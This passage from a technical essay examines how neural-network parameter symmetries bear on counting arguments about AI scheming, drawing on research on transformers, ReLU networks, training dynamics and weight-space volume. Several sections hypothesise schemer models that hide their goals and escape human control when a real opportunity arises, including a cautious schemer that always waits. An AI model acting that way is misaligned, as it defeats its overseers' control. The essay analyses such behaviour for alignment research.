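Transformers add symmetries of their own. In an attention layer, each head has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. If *x*ₘ and *x*ₙ are the rows of numbers that represent the words at positions *m* and *n*, the head computes the score

*x*ₘ *W*^*Q* (*W*^*K*)ᵀ *x*ₙᵀ,

which determines how much position *m* draws on position *n*. A function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The head then adds up the vectors *x*ₙ*W*^*V*(*W*^*O*)ᵀ in those proportions, and the layer adds up the results of all its heads.

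Reordering the heads therefore changes nothing. Within a head, the four matrices matter only through two products, *W*^*Q*(*W*^*K*)ᵀ and *W*^*V*(*W*^*O*)ᵀ, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out. One can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix *U* and the key matrix by the transpose of *U*⁻¹, because

(*W*^*Q* *U*)(*U*⁻¹(*W*^*K*)ᵀ) = *W*^*Q*(*W*^*K*)ᵀ.

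The value and output matrices allow the same trick with another invertible matrix.

Many current models have less of this freedom because they use rotary position encoding, which marks word order by placing a rotation between the query and key matrices. The angle depends on how far apart the two words are. This rotation sits between *U* and its inverse, so they cancel only if *U* commutes with it, meaning that the two give the same result in either order. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) identifies the matrices that commute. The rotation acts separately on pairs of coordinates, and *U* can only turn and stretch each pair. Some models also make several heads share one key matrix, so those heads have to change together. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the free numbers that remain. For a layer with 32 heads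 of dimension 128, the freedom between queries and keys is 32 × 128² = 524,288 numbers in a basic transformer. With rotary encoding and eight groups of heads, it falls to 8 × 128 = 1,024.

### Is the list complete?

A group of function-preserving symmetries is complete if it accounts for every case where two sets of weights give the same function. For tanh networks, reordering and sign flips are complete under known conditions. Héctor Sussmann proved this for one hidden layer in 1992, and Charles Fefferman soon extended it to deeper networks. The conditions exclude networks with unnecessary neurons. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can be anything. If two neurons have the same incoming weights, changing their outgoing weights from 2 and 3 to 1 and 4 doesn't change the function.

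For attention layers, Tran and colleagues describe a similar result from earlier work, which shows that for almost all weights, every change that leaves the function alone combines reordering heads and inserting invertible matrices. They prove the corresponding result for rotary encoding, which allows a smaller set of matrices. Both results concern a single attention layer, and a whole transformer may have further symmetries from the way its layers interact.

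ReLU networks do have further symmetries. A ReLU neuron with incoming weight 0 and bias −1 outputs zero on every input, and so does one with weight 0 and bias 0, but no reordering or positive rescaling turns one into the other. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call changes beyond reordering and rescaling hidden symmetries, and describe four ways in which they arise:

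- A neuron may be inactive on every input, so that small changes to its weights have no effect.
- Two neurons in neighbouring layers may never be active on the same input, in which case the weight between them never matters.
- A later neuron may output zero across a whole range of inputs, which erases whatever distinctions the earlier layers drew within that range.
- The signals that reach a layer may all lie in a flat slice of the space of possible signals. A neuron in the next layer can then tilt its threshold about that slice without changing its output.

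To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues generated 5,000 random networks for each of several architectures. For each network they estimated the functional dimension, the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter the function. If this is below the maximum, rescaling does not account for all the changes that leave the function alone. In networks of depth 4, at least 25% reached the maximum at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. At depth 6, the figures were 1%, 3% and 5%. These networks were untrained and much smaller than any language model, so the percentages are weak evidence about large trained models, but they show that hidden symmetries can be the normal case in a deep network.

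Hidden symmetries are rare in some shallower networks. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, find every function-preserving change for typical weights in networks with two hidden layers, if the first hidden layer is no wider than the input. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, their bounds imply that between 99.0% and 99.5% of the weight space has no hidden symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width two or more has some region of weight space without hidden symmetries. They also find regions where hidden symmetries exist although no smaller version of the network could compute the same function, so wasted neurons are not the only cause.

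Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give a different kind of complete list. They translate a ReLU network into a formula in a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1, then rewrite the formula using the logic's axioms. Apart from degenerate cases, two networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 if and only if a finite series of these rewrites turns one into the other. The two networks may have different numbers of layers. For example, *ρ*(1 − *ρ*(1 − *x*)) has two hidden layers and *ρ*(*x*) − *ρ*(*x* − 1) has one, but both give 0 for negative *x*, *x* itself between 0 and 1, and 1 for *x* above 1.

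Hidden symmetries usually apply only at particular weights. Xie and Smidt (*A Tale of Two Symmetries*, 2025) call a symmetry global if it preserves the function at all weights and local if it does so only at some. Swapping two neurons is a global symmetry, while swapping only their outgoing weights is local because it generally preserves the function only if the neurons have the same incoming weights. The proof that paired runs stay matched needs a global symmetry because the weights change during training and the runs must match at every step.

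### Why none of these changes can produce a schemer

Suppose that *w*_A are the weights of an aligned model and *w*_S those of a schemer. Some possible input *x*\* offers a convincing and real chance to escape human control, and the schemer takes it while the aligned model doesn't. So

*f*(*x*\*; *w*_S) ≠ *f*(*x*\*; *w*_A).

If a function-preserving change *M* turned the aligned model into the schemer, then *w*_S would equal *Mw*_A, and the two outputs would be equal. They differ, so no such *M* exists. A series of function-preserving changes can't do it either, since each one leaves the function the same.

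This proof uses only the definition of function-preserving, so it covers symmetries in any architecture, including hidden ones that nobody has discovered yet. It holds even if *x*\* never comes up in training and nobody could find it by testing.

Two networks that compute the same function are equally likely to carry out any given course of action in any environment, even a plan that involves waiting thousands of steps before acting on a scheme. A language model working as an agent applies the same function at every step. It turns the text so far into probabilities for the next piece of text, and any notes it writes become part of later inputs. Two networks with the same function therefore give the same probabilities at the first step, so they face the same possible inputs with the same probabilities at the second step, and so on.

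This assumes that nobody changes the weights again. Further training can affect two networks with the same function differently, because the gradient depends on the weights as well as on the function. Function-preserving symmetries can also affect which function training produces. In both cases, applying the symmetry itself still leaves the function unchanged.

Whether the proof settles the question about goals depends on what a goal is. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* distinguishes two views. One of them, goal reductionism, holds that talking about goals is a way to categorize patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network has learned many habits that different contexts trigger, and people may or may not find it useful to describe these habits as the pursuit of a goal. Two networks that behave identically in every possible situation therefore have the same goals, and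 the proof is enough to settle the question.

On the other view, goal realism, goals are structures inside the system that explain its behaviour. In an extreme version, the network has a "goal slot" whose contents one could replace while the rest of the network pursued the new goal just as well. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a slot, partly because keeping the machinery ready for every possible goal would take a lot of resources. They may be right, but the case against function-preserving symmetries would be weak if it depended on that. A goal realist can accept that the function stays the same and still ask whether the structure inside has changed.

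### If the goal is a structure inside the network

Belrose and Pope describe a hypothetical hospital planner with something like an inner objective. A language model proposes several plans for medical operations, a second network scores each plan for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. They use this example to argue that an inner objective may be a poor guide to overall behaviour. The example is also useful for testing what each symmetry does to an inner objective.

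Reordering the neurons of the scoring network changes their positions but keeps every connection between them. The neuron that detects unqualified surgeons might move from position 12 to position 40, for example. Positive rescaling can double a neuron's signal, but the next layer then gives that signal half the weight. The invertible matrices in attention mix coordinates, so a number that used to appear in one coordinate may end up spread over many. This is like redrawing a map with its grid turned, which changes the coordinates of the places but not the places themselves or the roads between them. In all of these cases, the scoring network gives the same plan the same score for the same reasons.

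Hidden symmetries can do more than relabel. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) gives an example that uses the identity *ρ*(*z*) − *ρ*(−*z*) = *z*. It has two networks with three hidden neurons each:

*ρ*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2) + *ρ*(−*x*₁ − 1) + *ρ*(−*x*₂ − 1) − 6

*ρ*(−*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 2) + *ρ*(*x*₁ + 1) + *ρ*(*x*₂ + 1) − 10

Each neuron in the second network is active exactly where its counterpart in the first is not. When *x*₁ is 3 and *x*₂ is 2, only the first neuron of the first network is active, and the output is 3 − 6 = −3. In the second network only the other two neurons are active, and the output is 4 + 3 − 10 = −3. The two networks agree on every other input too, because subtracting the second line from the first and applying the identity three times gives zero. But the two would seem to detect opposite things to someone who judged what a network detects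 by which neurons are active.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe a hidden symmetry that moves a threshold from one layer to the next. For example, *ρ*(*ρ*(*x*) − 2) and *ρ*(*ρ*(*x* + 1) − 3) are the same function. The first neuron becomes active at 0 in one network and at −1 in the other, but this doesn't affect the output because the second neuron stays at zero until *x* passes 2 in both.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study how much the hidden activity of a network with one hidden layer can change while its function stays the same. They prove that the symmetries they consider affect this activity only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features (the signals of individual neurons across inputs). They compare networks by measuring how similar the hidden activity is for each pair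 of test inputs. Two networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity. If a ReLU network has enough neurons and the test inputs are independent in a suitable sense, weight changes that preserve the function can bring its pattern arbitrarily close to perfect agreement or perfect disagreement with any chosen reference. With 20 test inputs, 189 neurons beyond the minimum are always enough.

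One could therefore add neurons to an aligned model that make its hidden activity closely resemble a schemer's without changing what the model does. Similar activity is thus weak evidence about motives when somebody could have arranged it. In ordinary training nobody arranges it, and a penalty on squared weights discourages padding the model with such neurons. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the smallest weights for a given function contain no padding and have only one pattern of similarity.

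Even a goal realist has good reason not to say that the added neurons give the model a schemer's goal. The simplest way to add them is to set their outgoing weights to zero. They might then compute whether an escape would succeed, but the result would never reach the output. Goal realism is attractive because inner goals are supposed to explain behaviour, and these neurons don't explain any of it.

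A harder case for the argument is a schemer so cautious that no input could convince it that an opportunity was real. It would reason about seizing power at every step, always conclude that it should wait, and compute exactly the same function as some aligned model. A goal realist could say that the two models have different goals, since this reasoning about power produces the output in one of them. If both were ReLU networks of the kind Zhang and Bölcskei cover, a finite series of rewritings would lead from one to the other.

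The proof above assumes that a schemer acts on its opportunity for some input, so it does not cover this case or refute the realist here. But the exception barely helps the counting argument. The worry about scheming is that a model will act when the opportunity comes, and this one never would unless somebody trained or altered it further. The rewritings might also pass through networks with different numbers of layers, and nothing suggests that any one rule would turn aligned models in general into overcautious schemers. Equal odds would require such a rule, which would also have to hold at all weights and preserve the initialization.

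### One behaviour, several goals

Another objection is that behaviour does not determine goals even in principle. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, makes this precise. Let *π* be an agent's policy, the rule for what it does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann split the policy into a reward *R*, which measures how good each outcome is, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward into a policy, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*.

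Many pairs of planner and reward give the same policy. An agent that collects gold coins may have a reward for coins and a planner that maximizes reward, or a penalty for coins and a planner that minimizes reward. Or its planner may produce *π* whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair does not solve the problem, because some of these perverse pairs are about as simple as the sensible one. Even an observer who knew everything a model would ever do could still describe it as a power-seeker whose planner always picks the actions that gain the least power.

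Even if one policy fits several goals, a function-preserving change to the weights doesn't alter which ones fit. The set of pairs (*p*, *R*) with *p*(*R*) = *π* depends only on the policy *π*, which the change leaves alone. But the change can affect which pair an observer would find most natural on looking inside the model.

A sign flip shows how this happens. Suppose a tanh neuron in the coin collector has a high output for plans that yield many coins, and its positive outgoing weight makes the network choose those plans. After the flip, the neuron has a low output for the same plans and a negative outgoing weight. An engineer who had labelled the neuron "reward" would now label it "cost" and conclude that the network minimizes cost. This is the switch from a maximizer with reward *R* to a minimizer with reward −*R*. The description of the goal has changed, but the network still collects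 the same coins and would respond in the same way to any chance to escape.

Carlsmith's argument leaves less room for such redescription, because it concerns models that pursue their goals coherently. That rules out planners that are perfectly bad at their task, but different rewards can still lead a competent planner to the same choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classify the rewards that remain consistent with various kinds of data, such as expert demonstrations or comparisons between courses of action. They also analyse how much this ambiguity matters for later uses of the reward, such as finding the best policy.

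Some transformations of the reward make no difference to a competent planner in any environment. Doubling every reward is one example. Another is potential shaping, which replaces the reward for moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′ with

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *a* is the action, *γ* is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, and Φ is any bounded function of the situation. Over a whole course of action, the amount added for arriving in each situation cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it, and only −Φ of the starting situation remains. Every plan from that start gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. For instance, a courier might earn £10 for delivering a parcel. Alternatively, the courier might get £4 for picking it up and £6 for delivering it, and have to return the £4 if the parcel never arrives. Leaving aside discounting,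 every route brings in the same total either way. One could say that the second courier "values picking up parcels", but no choice would ever depend on it.

Belrose and Pope discuss an older puzzle of this sort from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, about whether a frog that snaps at flies, which look to it like small black dots, is aiming at flies or at dots. If the frog's eye sends the same signals for flies and for other small black dots, both descriptions fit every snap. A function-preserving change to the frog's brain could not switch its aim from one to the other, because the two descriptions don't correspond to any difference in the frog.

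Other pairs of rewards agree only in some environments. Suppose a chest contains a coin half the time. A reward of 10 for finding the coin is worth 5 on average, the same as a reward of 5 for opening the chest whatever is inside. As long as the chance of a coin stays at 50%, an agent that maximizes its average reward makes the same choices with either. Now suppose the chance rises to 90%, and the agent can get 7 by walking away. An agent that values the coin expects 9 from the chest and opens it, while an agent that values opening the chest expects 5 and leaves. The two agents have different goals, but if both can learn that the chance has changed, they also have different functions, since they respond differently to that information.

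Aligned models and schemers differ in the same way as these two agents, except that the difference is in how they respond to a real chance of escape instead of the new odds. A symmetry that exchanged the two goals would have to change how the model responds to that chance, so it would no longer preserve the function.

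## Can function-preserving symmetries still influence which function is learned?

A function-preserving symmetry cannot turn an aligned model into a schemer, but it can still affect whether training produces one or the other, because gradient descent acts on the weights rather than directly on the function.

For example, a network with two weights, *u* and *v*, might compute *f*(*x*) = *uvx*. Its only training example is the input 1 with label 3, so its squared-error loss is ½(*uv* − 3)². Multiplying *u* by any nonzero number and dividing *v* by the same number leaves the product *uv* unchanged. The initial weights (*u*, *v*) = (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) therefore give the same function, *f*(*x*) = *x*.

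The derivative of the loss with respect to the product is *g* = *uv* − 3. By the chain rule, the derivatives with respect to *u* and *v* are *gv* and *gu*. At both starts *g* is −2, so with a step size of 0.1, one step adds 0.2*v* to *u* and 0.2*u* to *v*. The first start moves to (1.2, 1.2), with product 1.44, and the second moves to (2.1, 0.9), with product 1.89, so the two networks now compute different functions.

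The earlier proof that paired runs stay matched required an orthogonal transformation of the weights, and rescaling isn't orthogonal. To stay matched with the first run, the second would have to reach (2.4, 0.6), which requires a step in *u* twice as large as the first run's. The actual step is half as large as the first run's, because halving *v* halves the derivative with respect to *u*. So rescaling preserves the loss at all weights but isn't a symmetry of the training steps. Exchanging *u* and *v* is orthogonal, so those runs stay matched. The start (0.5, 2) leads to (0.9, 2.1), whose product is again 1.89.

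Both runs reach a product of 3, so the difference disappears in this example. It can last when several functions fit the data. Suppose a network computes *u*₁*v*₁*x*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂*x*₂, and the only training example is the input (1, 1) with label 3. Any two products that add up to 3 fit perfectly. If all four weights start at 1, the two products grow together and end at 1.5 each. If *u*₁ and *v*₁ start at 2 and 0.5 instead, the starting function is the same, but the first product grows faster. With very small steps, training ends at products of about 1.66 and 1.34. For the new input (1, 0), the first trained network gives 1.5 and the second gives about 1.66.

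### A conserved quantity, and how finite steps shrink it

With very small steps, gradient descent becomes a continuous motion in which *u* changes at the rate −*gv* and *v* at the rate −*gu*. Then *u*²/2 and *v*²/2 both change at the rate −*guv*, so their difference,

(*u*² − *v*²)/2,

never changes. This is a conserved quantity, and it comes from the rescaling symmetry. A slight rescaling moves the weights in the direction (*u*, −*v*). The loss stays the same in that direction, so the gradient is perpendicular to it. But (*u*, −*v*) is also the direction in which (*u*² − *v*²)/2 rises fastest, so following the gradient neither raises nor lowers it. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, call such a quantity a charge, by analogy with physics. The charge is 0 for the start (1, 1) and 1.875 for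 (2, 0.5).

Real training takes finite steps. After one of them, *u*² − *v*² becomes

(*u* − *ηgv*)² − (*v* − *ηgu*)² = (1 − *η*²*g*²)(*u*² − *v*²),

because the two terms containing −2*ηguv* cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the charge by 1 − *η*²*g*². In the example this factor is 1 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.96, and the charge falls from 1.875 to 1.8.

*Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of finite steps more generally. To a first approximation, gradient descent with step size *η* follows the continuous path for a slightly different loss, *L* + (*η*/4)‖∇*L*‖², where ‖∇*L*‖ is the length of the gradient. The starts (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both have a loss of 2, but their squared gradient lengths are 8 and 17, so with *η* = 0.1 their adjusted losses are 2.2 and 2.425. The added term generally breaks symmetries that stretch the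 weights. It preserves orthogonal symmetries, including the exchange of *u* and *v*, because they don't change the gradient's length.

### From balanced weights to sparse solutions

When the model trains on a single example, *g* approaches zero as the fit improves, and the charge stops shrinking at about 1.77. But noisy training keeps shrinking it. Suppose the label for the input 1 is 2 half the time and 4 half the time, and each step uses one example. The best product is still 3, but at that product *g* is always +1 or −1. The two signs don't cancel because the factor depends on *g*². With a step size of 0.01, the product stays fairly close to 3 while the charge loses about 0.01% per step, halving roughly every 7,000 steps.

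Aladrah and colleagues analyse this process by treating the product as fixed while the charge changes, because a step changes the product in proportion to *η* but the charge only in proportion to *η*². If the minibatches are independent, the average squared charge shrinks towards zero whenever *η*² times the average of *g*⁴ is less than twice the average of *g*². The weights then approach balance, with *u* and *v* equal in size.

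The next step in the argument is to measure how much of the weight space near balance corresponds to each value *w* of the product. Close to (0, 0), moving the weights hardly changes the product, so many weight settings have nearly the same small product. Further out, the same movement changes the product more. Changing coordinates from *u* and *v* to the product and the charge makes this exact. The change multiplies the area of a small patch of weight space by *u*² + *v*², which is 2|*w*| at balance. Two balanced points have the product *w*, one the negative of the other, and each contributes 1/(2|*w*|), so the total geometric weight of *w* is 1/|*w*|.

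For a network with several such pairs, the geometric weights multiply. In the example where the two products must add up to 3, the solution (1.5, 1.5) has weight 1/2.25, or about 0.44. The solution (2.9, 0.1) has weight 1/0.29, or about 3.4, nearly eight times as much. Sparse solutions, in which most of the products are close to zero, therefore get more weight.

The last step is the weakest. Aladrah and colleagues show that the charge approaches zero under their assumptions, but they explicitly don't claim that stochastic gradient descent picks products in proportion to 1/|*w*|. It couldn't do so exactly, because 1/|*w*| integrates to infinity near zero. But they cite other work in which noise favours sparse solutions in models of this type, so the direction of the preference is better supported than its size.

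They also design a network whose training favours chosen values. Each output coefficient is ½*v*(3*u*² − *v*² + 3), which equals 1 at the point (0, 1) and −1 at (0, −1). The coefficient's derivatives with respect to *u* and *v* are both zero at those points, so no training example can move the weights away. The task was to recover 1,770 hidden numbers, each 1 or −1, from 1,062 measurements that mixed them all together. Infinitely many solutions fit the measurements. Over ten runs, ordinary regression ended with a total error of about 893, or half a unit per number, while the designed network recovered every number almost exactly. The network's loss included no penalty, but the experimenters added noise to its training labels to keep the mechanism going. The influence can therefore be strong when someone who knows what the answer should look like arranges the weights to favour it.

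### Why decay and noise favour symmetric weights

*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) proves a more general result about reflections of the weights that leave the loss unchanged. The mirror of such a reflection is the set of weights it keeps in place. Swapping two neurons in a layer is one example, and its mirror contains all the networks in which those two neurons are identical. Flipping the sign of a tanh neuron's weights is another, and its mirror contains all the networks in which those weights are zero. Many rescaling and rotation symmetries also include reflections.

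If a mirror symmetry leaves a network's parameters exactly unchanged, gradient descent keeps them that way. For example, two identical neurons in a layer can be swapped without changing the parameters. They receive identical gradients, so they stay identical, and the layer can only compute what a layer with one neuron fewer could. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) prove in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* that such a network behaves throughout training like one with fewer parameters.

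A random start almost never lies exactly on a mirror, so something has to draw the weights towards it. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, can do this. If two neurons have corresponding weights of 1 and 3, the squares sum to 10. Moving both to their average, 2, reduces the sum to 8. Ziyin proves that under a mild smoothness condition, once the penalty is strong enough, every minimum of the loss lies on the mirror.

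The two-weight network shows why a finite penalty is enough. Suppose its loss includes weight decay of strength *γ*, given by *γ*(*u*² + *v*²). For a given product *w*, this penalty is smallest when the two weights have equal magnitude, where it equals 2*γ*|*w*|. The best product is then 3 − 2*γ*, which reaches exactly zero when *γ* is 1.5. A network with a single weight *w* can represent the same functions but lacks the rescaling symmetry. With the penalty *γw*², it would settle at 3/(1 + 2*γ*), which shrinks as *γ* grows but never reaches zero.

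Strong gradient noise can have a similar effect without any decay. Near a mirror, each minibatch step multiplies the weights' distance from the mirror by some factor. Suppose half the minibatches multiply the distance by 1.5 and half by 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so training on all the data at once would move the weights away from the mirror. But one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a long random sequence almost always brings the weights closer. Ziyin's condition for this is that the average logarithm of the factor is negative. The condition can hold even when moving away from the mirror would lower the loss, if the learning rate is high or the gradients differ greatly between minibatches.

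This analysis applies only close to a mirror, so it doesn't show how often training gets there. But experiments by Ziyin, Xu and Chuang support the role of symmetry. They trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, starting with some of the hidden neurons identical. Both stochastic gradient descent and Adam got stuck, with a higher loss when more neurons were identical. They then removed the symmetries by adding a small fixed random shift to the weights inside the loss, together with ordinary weight decay. After that, the number of identical neurons at the start no longer affected the final result.

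*Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, by Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), suggests that symmetries work like Occam's razor, because symmetric weights have lower capacity and both weight decay and noise push training towards them. They also hypothesise that training settles on the degree of symmetry that matches the task's complexity, and report that wider networks trained on the same task do end up with similar degrees of symmetry.

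A preference for lower capacity could make scheming more or less likely. A schemer has to work out when it is in training and whether an escape would succeed, which may take capacity that an aligned model doesn't need. But an aligned goal may be complicated to represent, while a schemer can have a simple one. None of these experiments compares the two.

### Weights, functions and volume

Suppose *u* and *v* can each be only −1, 0 or 1. There are nine weight settings but only three functions, since the product of *u* and *v* must also be −1, 0 or 1. Five settings give 0, two give 1 and two give −1. The zero function has a probability of 1/3 if all functions are equally likely, but 5/9 if all weight settings are. Counting algorithms would first require deciding whether a network with *u* = 0 computes its output differently from one with *v* = 0.

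The indifference objection applies to any of these counts that has no connection to training. Weight settings are connected to training because developers draw the starting weights at random. Weights are continuous, so the relevant quantity is a volume, meaning the probability that the initialization gives to a region of weight space.

Every tanh layer with ten distinct, active neurons has 3.7 billion equivalent versions, whatever function it computes. If an aligned model and a schemer both use all ten neurons, their orbits are the same size, so orbit size gives neither one more volume and cancels out of the odds.

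The difference comes from functions that don't need every neuron, because some weights of the spare neurons can then vary without changing the function. Making two of the ten neurons identical halves the number of distinct orderings, but it also adds a continuous family of weights that give the same function. Simpler functions can therefore occupy more volume in weight space even when they have fewer distinct orderings.

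Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate such volumes for trained networks. They start from one set of trained weights, choose many random directions, and search along each for the distance at which the network's behaviour changes noticeably. These distances describe a region around the trained weights, and its volume under the initialization is the chance that a random draw would land there. They usually count a change as noticeable when the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, reaches 0.01.

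Volume is hard to estimate mainly because rare long directions dominate it. Volume in *n* dimensions grows with the *n*th power of distance, so with 31 million weights, making a region 1% wider in every direction would multiply its volume by about 10^134,000. A simple random sample misses the long directions and can give an answer millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often, using the averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores, and correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. The result is very unlikely to be much too high, but it may still be far too low.

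For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate that a network drawn at random from the initialization distribution has a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving like the trained model. They compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. They tested behaviour on only 20 passages of text, so networks that pass the test could still differ on other inputs.

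They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each, one trained normally and the other trained to fail on new images, as in Goldstein's experiment. The sabotaged network had the larger volume for much of training, but at around step 30,000 it began to overfit seriously and its volume fell below the ordinary network's. The final difference also appeared when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, where the two networks were indistinguishable. This supports the idea that networks that generalize well take up more weight space, though the experiment compared only one kind of deliberately damaged network with an ordinary one.

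Volume is still only one part of the odds. For two regions *A* and *B* of weight space that both have low training loss, Scherlis and Belrose derive a formula equivalent to

P(*A*)/P(*B*) = (*V*_A/*V*_B) × (*D*_A/*D*_B).

Here *V* is a region's volume under the initialization, and *D* is the average factor by which training has raised the probability density there. If *D* depended only on the training loss, regions with equal loss would have odds proportional to their volumes. Scherlis and Belrose think *D* probably depends on more than the loss in real networks. They find it more plausible that the differences in volume outweigh the differences in density, and their measurements are consistent with that but don't test it directly.

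Small differences in the width of each goal's region could outweigh large differences in the number of goals. Carlsmith's imaginary ratio of 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal is about 10^30. In a network the size of Pythia 31M, if each schemer's region were just 1% narrower in every direction than an aligned model's, the difference in volume would overwhelm that ratio. If the schemers' regions were 1% wider, the difference in volume would again dwarf the ratio, but in the schemers' favour.

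### Should one count algorithms instead?

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that its parody should count the programs that implement an algorithm instead of counting functions. The count would include programs with extra bits that do nothing.

One way to count programs is to treat every endless string of random bits as a program. If the first *n* bits fully specify an algorithm, every string that begins with those bits implements it, so the algorithm's share of all strings is 2^−*n*. Suppose a program that finds the pattern in the data takes 100 bits, and one that memorizes the examples takes 200. The first gets 2^100 times the share of the second. Counted this way, programs that generalize are more numerous, even though memorizing leaves many more choices open for how to handle new inputs.

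Hubinger then applies the method to schemers. Suppose an aligned model and a schemer need equally long descriptions of the world and of how to search for plans, so they differ only in their objectives. The aligned objective takes *a* bits to specify. The schemer's takes *l* bits to specify that it is long-term, and *b* more to specify which long-term objective it is. If *a* is 20, *l* is 15 and *b* is 10, each schemer needs 25 bits, so it is 32 times less likely than the aligned model. But the last ten bits can be anything, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 such schemers, and together they are 32 times more likely than the aligned model. In general, by this count, schemers are together more likely than the aligned model whenever *l* is less than *a*.

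Belrose replied that this is not indifference, because it gives exponentially more probability to shorter programs. Hubinger answered that each random bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from this. Both descriptions are accurate. Flipping any chosen bit is a symmetry of the random string, but it can change what the string does as a program, so algorithms end up with unequal probabilities even though both values of each bit are equally likely.

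Belrose's more important objection was that we have no reason to expect reasoning about random programs to apply to neural networks. Gradient descent doesn't write a random program, and even if most random programs were schemers, Belrose would take that as a reason not to model machine learning with them. Hubinger agreed that training doesn't follow a pure preference for simplicity, but considered such a preference a reasonable first approximation because networks generally don't overfit. Hubinger also called applying such theory to real systems "quite fraught".

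Hubinger seems right that counting functions leaves out something important. Scherlis and Belrose's own volume measurements also give more weight to functions that can be implemented in more ways. But the conclusion about schemers assumes that *l* is less than *a*, which networks' success on new examples doesn't establish. It also doesn't follow that the number of bits needed to describe an objective corresponds to the volume that a network with that objective takes up.

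One could try to measure that volume directly. Scherlis and Belrose hope their method will eventually help detect scheming, but no published measurement of this kind appears to involve scheming goals. Measuring one schemer and one aligned model would not be enough to test Hubinger's claim, because each of the 1,024 schemers in the example has a smaller share than the aligned model. An experimenter would also need to estimate how many separate regions of each kind there are and how strongly training favours each one.

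Scherlis and Belrose suggest that it would be more direct to estimate the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given final behaviour. For scheming, that volume would be almost exactly the share of seeds that produce a schemer.

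## Which symmetries change the function, and what follows from them?

A function-changing symmetry leaves the training problem unchanged but turns one trained function into another. The reflection in the two-weight regression, whose only training example is the input (2, 1) with label 3, is an example. It exchanges the equally likely solutions (1.4, 0.2) and (1, 1), which give different outputs for the new input (0, 1). Much research on symmetry in weight space instead concerns changes that leave the function alone.

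### What a symmetry can preserve

Zhao and colleagues classify symmetries by what they preserve. The strictest kind is a function-preserving symmetry, such as doubling *u* and halving *v* in the network *uvx*.

A symmetry of the loss keeps the loss the same on every possible data point, though the outputs may change. Zhao and colleagues take the example of a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, with a loss that depends only on the inner products between these lists. An inner product is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If two images produce the outputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their inner product is 0.6. Rotating every output by a quarter turn gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), whose inner product is also 0.6. The outputs for unseen images rotate by the same quarter turn, so any two images are exactly as similar as before.

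Ordinary labelled data allow even less freedom. If a transformation preserves the squared error for every input and every possible label, it can't change the output. When the label equals the original output, the error is zero before the transformation, so it must also be zero afterwards, which requires the same output.

A data-dependent symmetry keeps the outputs or the loss the same only on particular data points. In the regression example, adding (*t*, −2*t*) to the weights, for any number *t*, leaves the output for (2, 1) the same because 2*t* − 2*t* = 0, but changes the output for (0, 1) by −2*t*. With *t* = −0.4, this turns the weights (1.4, 0.2) into (1, 1). For networks with activation functions, Zhao and colleagues give an explicit family of such symmetries for one data point at a time and leave open whether similar families exist for larger batches.

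Finally, a distribution symmetry keeps only an average the same. Suppose half of all inputs are (1, 0) with label 1, and the other half are (0, 1) with label 0. The average squared error is then ½(*w*₁ − 1)² + ½*w*₂². Exchanging the two errors turns the weights (1.5, 0) into (1, 0.5) without changing this average. The original weights are off by 0.5 on (1, 0) and exactly right on (0, 1), and the new weights are the other way round. So a distribution symmetry can change behaviour even on inputs that training uses. It has less freedom if the model is perfect. When the average loss is zero and no single loss is negative, the loss must be zero on essentially every input from the distribution, and the transformed model must be perfect there too. (Zhao and colleagues' own example preserves the average signed error, in which overestimates cancel underestimates, so it can change the squared loss.)

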